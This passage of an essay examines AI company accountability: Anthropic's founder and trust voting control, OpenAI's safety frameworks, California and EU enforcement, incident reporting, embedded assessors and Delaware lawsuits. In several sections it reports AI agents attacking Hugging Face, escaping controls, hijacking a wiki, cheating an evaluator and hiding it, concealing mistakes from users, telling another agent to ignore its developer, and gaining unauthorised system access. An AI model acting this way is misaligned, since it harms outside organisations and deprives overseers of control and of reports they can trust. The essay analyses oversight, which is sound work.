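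The countdown would begin only after five of the seven founders had left. If only three remained, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the ordinary vote. The Straits Times reported that the September draft counted founders' successors as well as the founders, which could extend the arrangement.

Founders lose their place if they quit, die, are removed for cause or dispose of too many shares. Each can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep their vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They can therefore fulfil their non-binding pledges to give away 80% without losing that vote. Dario Amodei's remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price, a very small share of the company he would help control.

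If the trust still has its Class T share when founder control ends, it keeps its rights over the board, and Class A shareholders decide the other seats. The board would then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so neither a hostile buyer nor ordinary shareholders with a good reason could replace the board quickly.

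### Who the trustees are and whom the founders answer to

Because trustees choose their successors, a group that has become too friendly with the company can appoint more people like itself. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they face frequent review, but only by one another. Self-selection may be hard to avoid, because letting investors choose the trustees would defeat the trust's purpose, and nobody has a practical way for humanity to elect them.

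Trustees who own no shares in a company still have a financial reason not to annoy its managers if they hope to work there. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee, but barring trustees from taking such jobs for a few years after they leave would reduce this conflict of interest.

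The trustees' limited experience of AI safety is a more serious weakness. The first five included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. By the summer only three trustees remained: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they knew more about foreign policy and economic disruption than about the risk of losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about that risk. In October the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

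These trustees are well qualified to judge whether a board is doing its job, and they can ask specialists for help. But they have to recognise a technical warning before they can question the directors about it. The directors they appoint might recognise warnings that the trustees miss. In October, though, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and neither is known for work on AI safety.

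The founders face even less outside scrutiny as a group. Nobody outside Founder LLC can tell them how to use the Class F share, and public shareholders cannot take it away. A board majority could dismiss a founder for cause, which would also threaten that founder's vote, but the trust cannot form a majority alone. Sharing control among seven people is still safer than giving it to one, as SpaceX has done, if the seven are willing to disagree. They have worked together for years, and Anthropic expects them to agree on the mission.

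### What the prospectus warns investors about

Anthropic told investors much of this before they bought shares. It described its structure as having no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete a merger or takeover the company does not want.

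Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its mission may conflict with stockholders' interests and may lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reported.

Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than it could get insurance to cover. Victims or governments would bear any cost beyond the company's own assets and insurance. The trustees are supposed to consider people who own no shares when they choose directors, but victims who own no shares would have had no vote for the trustees or the directors.

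## Turning a broad mission into commitments that can be checked

Directors, trustees and attorneys general can act on a broken promise only if they can tell that the company has broken it. A promise to benefit all of humanity gives them little help, because it can justify both releasing a model and withholding it. Holding the company to its mission requires turning that mission into promises specific enough for an outsider to check.

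### What a checkable promise contains

A promise of this kind has seven parts:

- the interest it protects;
- the trigger, or the event that brings it into force;
- the action the company must then take;
- the person responsible;
- the deadline;
- the evidence that outsiders will see;
- the consequence if the company fails.

Humanity is too large a group to start with, so a developer could start with a smaller group within it, such as people whose computers an AI agent might break into. A promise that OpenAI's models will not enter other people's systems without permission would cover only a small part of the mission, but Hugging Face could have shown in July 2026 that OpenAI had broken it. Promises about harm are usually easier to check than promises about benefit, because a victim can point to the harm, while measuring a benefit requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Anyone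 could check whether a company had kept a promise to offer free access to a basic model in every country where that is legal, but the company could keep that promise and still leave most people worse off.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains one rule that comes close to having all seven parts. The company published the document four weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The trigger, the action and the deadline are clear. But three teams share the responsibility, so each could wait for the others. The rule also does not require OpenAI to publish a record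 of the alarms or to penalise a team that lets the activity continue.

### Rewriting one sentence

Most of what developers publish is looser. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says about outside review, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". OpenAI cannot break this promise, because "may" also allows it to ask nobody. The table adds the missing parts one at a time. Its details, including the 30 days, are illustrative.

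| Part | Addition | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | To protect people whose computers a model could attack, | "We consulted an expert on something else." |
| Trigger | before releasing any model whose tests cannot rule out Tier 2 hacking ability, | "This model did not need outside review." |
| Action | OpenAI will have an outside evaluator try to defeat the model's safeguards. | "We had a useful conversation." |
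| Person responsible | The head of safety systems will arrange this | "We thought another team was doing it." |
| Deadline | and give the evaluator at least 30 days. | "They had the weekend." |
| Evidence | OpenAI will publish the evaluator's report, without details that would help attackers. | "The evaluator was satisfied." |
| Consequence | OpenAI will not release the model until the Safety and Security Committee has read the report and approved the release in writing. | "We will do better next time." |

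Tier 2 is OpenAI's term for a model that would help small groups carry out many more cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The trigger for the review is the weakest part of the new version. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment", so it could avoid the review by deciding that the tests had ruled out Tier 2. To prevent this, OpenAI could publish in advance which test scores count. It could also use a cruder trigger, such as every new flagship model, which would waste some of the evaluators' time on harmless models but leave much less to argue about. The committee could still approve a release after a damning report, but it would know that the public would read the report too.

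### Safety frameworks as partial standards

Developers' safety frameworks already contain some of these parts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, and top management decides.

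Together these rules set a minimum standard for only a small part of the mission, because the framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would not cover a product that harmed a few dozen teenagers.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can easily check the announcement, but OpenAI makes the judgment about overall risk itself, and its level of protection would depend partly on the least careful developer.

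Astra was the first test of the halt rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI had placed at that level. The framework contained no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, moved other work into more secure environments and described the new controls on its website. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

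Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule depends on what "specified" means. If a blog post is enough, OpenAI can argue that it had specified its safeguards and was free to carry on. If the safeguards had to be in the framework, it broke the rule. The text does not settle this or name anyone who could, so outsiders could not show a breach even though the rule's trigger and required action were unusually clear.

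### What California and the EU can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework from January 2026. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the use of models inside the company.

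The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject and to comply with what it wrote, but it does not set the thresholds or require outside assessment. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer can therefore lower a standard before explaining why, and it does not need anyone to accept the explanation.

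Under the *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (Counsel Stack, 2026), a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The public may see only a summary. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company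 with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Meeting these requirements does not make a company safe. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

At the end of 2026 neither system had much of a record. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack and was also monitoring whether the industry complied with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November, but the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable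 Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the older laws also let the state seek court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company than the money. The state also claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested, so even a promise made outside the official framework can create legal trouble. OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission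 planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises can lower that risk by promising less. OpenAI already had the Preparedness Framework when it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It chose the new document as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it gives the EU.

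| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can attack well-defended systems on its own | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | "Tier 3": no halt, only a general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers important new agents | Covers them "in some cases" |
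| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and it is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control and harmful manipulation | Not tracked as categories of their own | Both included, though OpenAI calls much of this work exploratory |

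Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one. The campaign's best evidence is the first row of the table. Both documents define the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the older one requires the company to stop, and OpenAI has not made that document its official framework. The difference on internal models matters too, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The campaign's case is weaker on outside testing, since the older promise already depended on OpenAI's judgment of whether testing was necessary.

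In the last two rows, OpenAI promised more than before. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it includes models that evade human control. The EU code adds manipulation. OpenAI therefore promised more where regulators fixed the content and less where they left it to the company. One pair of documents is weak evidence for a general rule, but this is what one would expect from a company with competent lawyers. The pattern suggests that legislators who want a halt rule will have to write one themselves.

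OpenAI (2026) gives a more innocent reason for having two documents. It says the new one explains how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go further than the law. This explanation has some merit, because a company that risked a fine for every departure from an experimental policy would probably stop experimenting or stop publishing the policy. OpenAI has also asked for more law of this kind, proposing a federal framework in June 2026 that would build on SB 53 and similar measures in New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

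The older document still has some legal force. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could therefore violate the law if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has already tried to hold OpenAI to the text of the newer framework. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The framework describes risk tiers for new models, but OpenAI's published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra used the Preparedness Framework's ratings instead of these tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with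 the law.

The accusation is partly right. For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, the missing labels hardly matter, because the top tiers match the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned one.

The real gap is loss of control, for which the framework has three tiers based on how well a model can work alone and evade monitoring. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. OpenAI can reply that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never promised to publish them. But SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of each assessment and the result. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the three-tier framework, it owed the public a summary. If it did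 not, it would have to explain why an assessment was not practicable only weeks after its agents had escaped.

A single figure in each report would have prevented the argument. If a court found one violation for each of the three models, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million, which is trivial for a company of its size, and the finding itself would probably hurt it more.

### Scoring the frameworks

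Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each developer a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
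|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall. Some competitor has already put each of those practices in writing, which rebuts a common excuse for scoring lower. The gap is widest in governance, where a developer can appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors without any new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

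Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own practice than to letting outsiders hold it to account. The low percentages need some care, though. The criteria follow a proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. Companies that disagree with the proposal will score badly for reasons they might defend. The study also grades what companies wrote, not what they did, and it predates OpenAI's newer framework, which might score differently.

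The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index also put Anthropic first, but its other results were rather different. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. Frameworks were only one of its six subjects, which also included present-day harms and how much companies disclose, so a developer with a good framework and careless practices would do worse in the index than in the SaferAI study. The index also included the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not among SaferAI's twelve, and left out Cohere. Cohere's last place in the SaferAI study therefore does not mean that it is the least safe developer, because it had at least published a framework to grade.

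Raters of ordinary companies disagree as well. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance performance, and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their scores. Differences in how the agencies measured the same subject explained 56% of the disagreement, differences in which subjects they covered explained 38%, and differences in how they weighted the subjects explained 6%. If AI scorecards differ for the same reasons, agreeing on weights would do little to reconcile them. Someone judging a developer will learn more from the individual items and the evidence behind them than from a total score or letter grade.

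### Where numerical targets help

All twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. They tend to rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues want developers to state a maximum probability for each level of harm. Without these limits, a company sets its tolerance implicitly by choosing its safeguards, and nobody can see when it starts accepting more risk.

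A number would make that change visible, but it would not make the promise easy to check. Suppose a developer promises to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the true risk were ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Outsiders would therefore have to judge the developer on something they could observe more often.

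Those substitutes are also risky because people neglect whatever a measure leaves out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. If OpenAI judged its staff by how often they answered an alarm within 30 minutes, the easiest way to do well would be to call more alarms false. An auditor could reduce this temptation by rechecking a random sample of dismissed alarms, so that a hasty dismissal counted against the team.

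Other numbers are harder to abuse. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required its monitors to cover all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors had not run on the tests that led to the attack, so an outsider who checked their coverage in June 2026 would have found the problem, though full coverage would not prove that the monitors work. Numbers are most useful for checking minimum steps like this, which a company controls and can record, and least useful as scores to maximise, especially if anyone's bonus depends on them.

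### Outside standards for benefit corporations

Company law could provide a standard for the mission as a whole. Delaware law requires a company to use an outside standard only if its own certificate of incorporation does. Many other states follow a model law that is stricter as written. California's version, for example, requires a benefit corporation to publish an annual report assessing its social and environmental performance against an independent body's standard.

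Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, would have had to do this if they had taken California's form instead of Delaware's. It might not have achieved much, because the company picks the standard and the model law does not require an audit of the result. The best-known standard, from the nonprofit B Lab, covers matters such as the treatment of workers, suppliers and the environment, so a developer could score well on it while releasing a dangerous model. And because raters disagree as much as Berg and colleagues found, a company can look for a standard that gives it a high score. An outside standard would constrain an AI developer more if the state chose it and it covered the testing and release of models.

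## Obtaining the evidence: reports, records and outside assessors

The company that makes a commitment usually also holds the evidence of whether it kept that commitment. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what it must hand over by law, and what it lets assessors see.

### Reports on the mission

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts about the company's performance against them, and the board's own assessment. The law does not require an audit, and the company need not publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its first statement may not be due until October 2027.

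The restructuring agreements are stricter. They require OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. There was no obvious news coverage of one by early December, but OpenAI may have put it online without announcing it. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the attorneys general could prove the breach without inside information. They would find it harder to challenge a report that was on time but disclosed very little.

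Before the report was due, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it should cover. The table rephrases the most useful ones as questions and compares them with what outsiders already knew.

| Question for the report | What outsiders knew from other sources |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as safety and security issues? | OpenAI had published no definition by September 2026 |
| When has the Safety and Security Committee delayed or stopped a model? | Kolter testified to two formal requests for a delay, but the details are not public |
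| When did managers tell the committee about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack? | Nothing |
| What staff, money and technical access does the committee have? | There was no public sign of dedicated staff |
| How do directors handle conflicts between the two boards, and does the Foundation's board have its own lawyers? | Directors must take annual training, but no actual conflict is public |
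| Would the Foundation and the committee keep their powers if OpenAI listed its shares? | OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and the campaign was still asking it to confirm this |

The most informative answer in the table came from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. The campaign also wants figures for the committee's resources, so readers can compare them from year to year.

Accurate reports can still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's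 indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but it would have fit a factor of 1.3 equally well, and only someone with the private version could have noticed the difference.

### Incident reports

Regulators receive some information that companies do not choose to publish. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

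The Hugging Face attack may not have met this definition, since nobody was hurt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relates a UN scientific panel's account that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, but the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies. The EU's code of practice is clearer, because developers that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days.

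OpenAI began publishing incident reports in September 2026. The first six described models that hid mistakes from users and one that told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The earliest case was from October 2025. Reuters had recently reported that OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

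OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. In its lawsuit, California describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state may be counting more broadly than OpenAI, and no court has tested the figure.

Incident reports are more useful if the company also explains how thoroughly it searched for incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Outsiders can criticise such a search, for example because it did not cover everyday use of models inside the company.

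### Stockholders' right to inspect records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder, however small their holding, inspect certain company records for a "proper purpose" connected with their investment. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the stockholder has a credible basis for suspecting it. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited inspection to formal documents, such as board minutes, the papers directors received before a decision, and directors' questionnaires about their independence. Stockholders usually can't get emails or chat messages. The company can also insist on confidentiality, so a stockholder may learn something important and be unable to tell the public, though the records may help later in court.

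Anyone who owns a single Anthropic share can request company records, but enforcing the balancing duty takes a much larger holding. OpenAI has no listed shares, so only its existing stockholders can request its records. The independence questionnaires would help them find out how OpenAI's board judges its directors' business ties.

Stockholders in the PBC would probably learn less about the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee's minutes are the Foundation's records, not the PBC's, so a stockholder who asked what the committee knew in June would probably see only what the PBC's own directors had received. If the warnings never left the testing team, the board would have no papers about them.

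### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can look beyond the board's papers. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage was too late to catch the Hugging Face attack, and it cannot establish whether a company's monitors cover all its internal work.

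Assessors on a short visit may not have time to analyse all the evidence themselves. After the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, work on site for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

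In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic gave it to six METR staff in October, along with office space and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator in the top of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

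OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements that have the clearest terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception |
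| Length | Amodei pledged permanent access | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, periods and questions, including some training data | A handful of models, selected tests and related records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
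| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified | Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and report refused requests |

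METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

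Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection.

Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

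Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without approval. This requirement may deter employees from reporting bad news about a manager.

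None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not justify describing the access as employee-like. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, goes further and argues that an investigation is not independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers.

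As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the more serious gap in holding the company to account. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to examine how test results affect release decisions. The ban on publishing results about internal models also matters, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still unreleased.

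The Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. This gives the committee a source of information that does not depend on managers. It may not have had one before the attack.

No law obliges either company to host these assessors, so each could presumably withdraw their access. OpenAI could let the pilots expire. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot send its examiners away. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, although a company that expelled METR after a critical report would attract a lot of attention.

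Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Under that pledge, either company could still replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

### A register of decisions

Assessors could check a company's conduct more easily if it recorded its important decisions as it made them. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to begin by publishing who has the power to stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already running, and who checks those decisions from outside the company. Developers would do this without waiting for a law or for their rivals to act, and would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one.

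Each answer would need a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. "We have not yet stopped anything" would be an acceptable answer if true. The public could supply a name and a number for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but no dates.

The second part of the proposal is a record of each important decision, which the company would write before acting. It would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether it was still reversible and, once known, what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. The summary would leave out the names of people who objected, so that junior staff could object safely, but would name anyone who overrode a warning. The record would address Bovens's problem of many hands.

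A company's lawyers would probably dislike keeping signed records of overridden warnings, because claimants would want to find them. Managers might respond by having the real argument off the record and writing down a tidier one. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that the records would also help a company defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They accept that records achieve little if they can't lead to consequences.

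The sample entry below is for an invented company and model. It contains more than the public summary would, because outsiders also need to see the options and how each would affect the company's constituencies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Model M to 5,000 business customers on 1 March 2027, with internet access turned off |
| Decision owner | Maria Lund, chief executive; signed 24 February 2027 |
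| Options | Release to everyone; limited release; delay of eight weeks |
| Evidence | Internal tests, and 30 days of testing by an outside evaluator. The model tried to get past a network restriction in 3 of 400 runs and failed each time. |
| Effect on investors | The limited release gives up an estimated $200 million in sales this quarter. A full delay would give up $350 million. |
| Effect on users | Business customers get a model that finishes more long tasks. It misreported its work in 1.2% of tests, compared with 0.9% for the previous model. Other users wait. |
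| Effect on the public | The main risk is unauthorised access to other people's computers. Turning off internet access reduces it. |
| Effect on safety staff | Reviewers had 12 working days and had asked for 15. Four people will move to monitoring the release. |
| Reasons | The outside evaluator could not defeat the network restriction. The limited release will show how the model behaves in ordinary work. |
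| Dissent | Two reviewers wanted the eight-week delay because no test covered many agents working together. Lund overrode them because customers in this release can run only one agent at a time. |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes. It can withdraw the model within an hour, and last tested this on 10 February. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or within seven days of any unauthorised access to an outside system |
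| Outcome | To be completed at the review |

An outsider could check some of this without access to the company. The evaluator could confirm that it had 30 days, customers could confirm that they can run only one agent, and anyone could see whether the review took place on time. The sales estimates would be hard to verify. People who gave the public's interests more weight could also still think Lund should have delayed the release. But if the company later let customers run many agents at once, there would be a record that it knew nobody had tested this.

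## Challenging a board's decision in court

The record of a bad decision can support a lawsuit, but in Delaware only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. A judge will mostly look at how the directors reached the decision, and much less at whether it was the best one.

### Who can sue over the balancing duty

Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Stockholders can pool their holdings to reach the minimum.

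| | Anthropic (listed) | OpenAI (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 | $1.25 trillion in a 2026 funding round |
| Value of 2% | About $22 billion | About $25 billion |
| Smallest holding that can sue | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 | About $25 billion |

OpenAI's threshold was worth about $10 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion, and about $17 billion by May 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will immediately fall to $2 million, exposing its directors to many more possible plaintiffs.

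At Anthropic, the number of shares required depends on the share price. If an AI disaster halved the price, an investor would need about 48,200 shares to sue over the decision that caused it. Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must normally also have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so a critic cannot buy stock after an incident and then sue over it.

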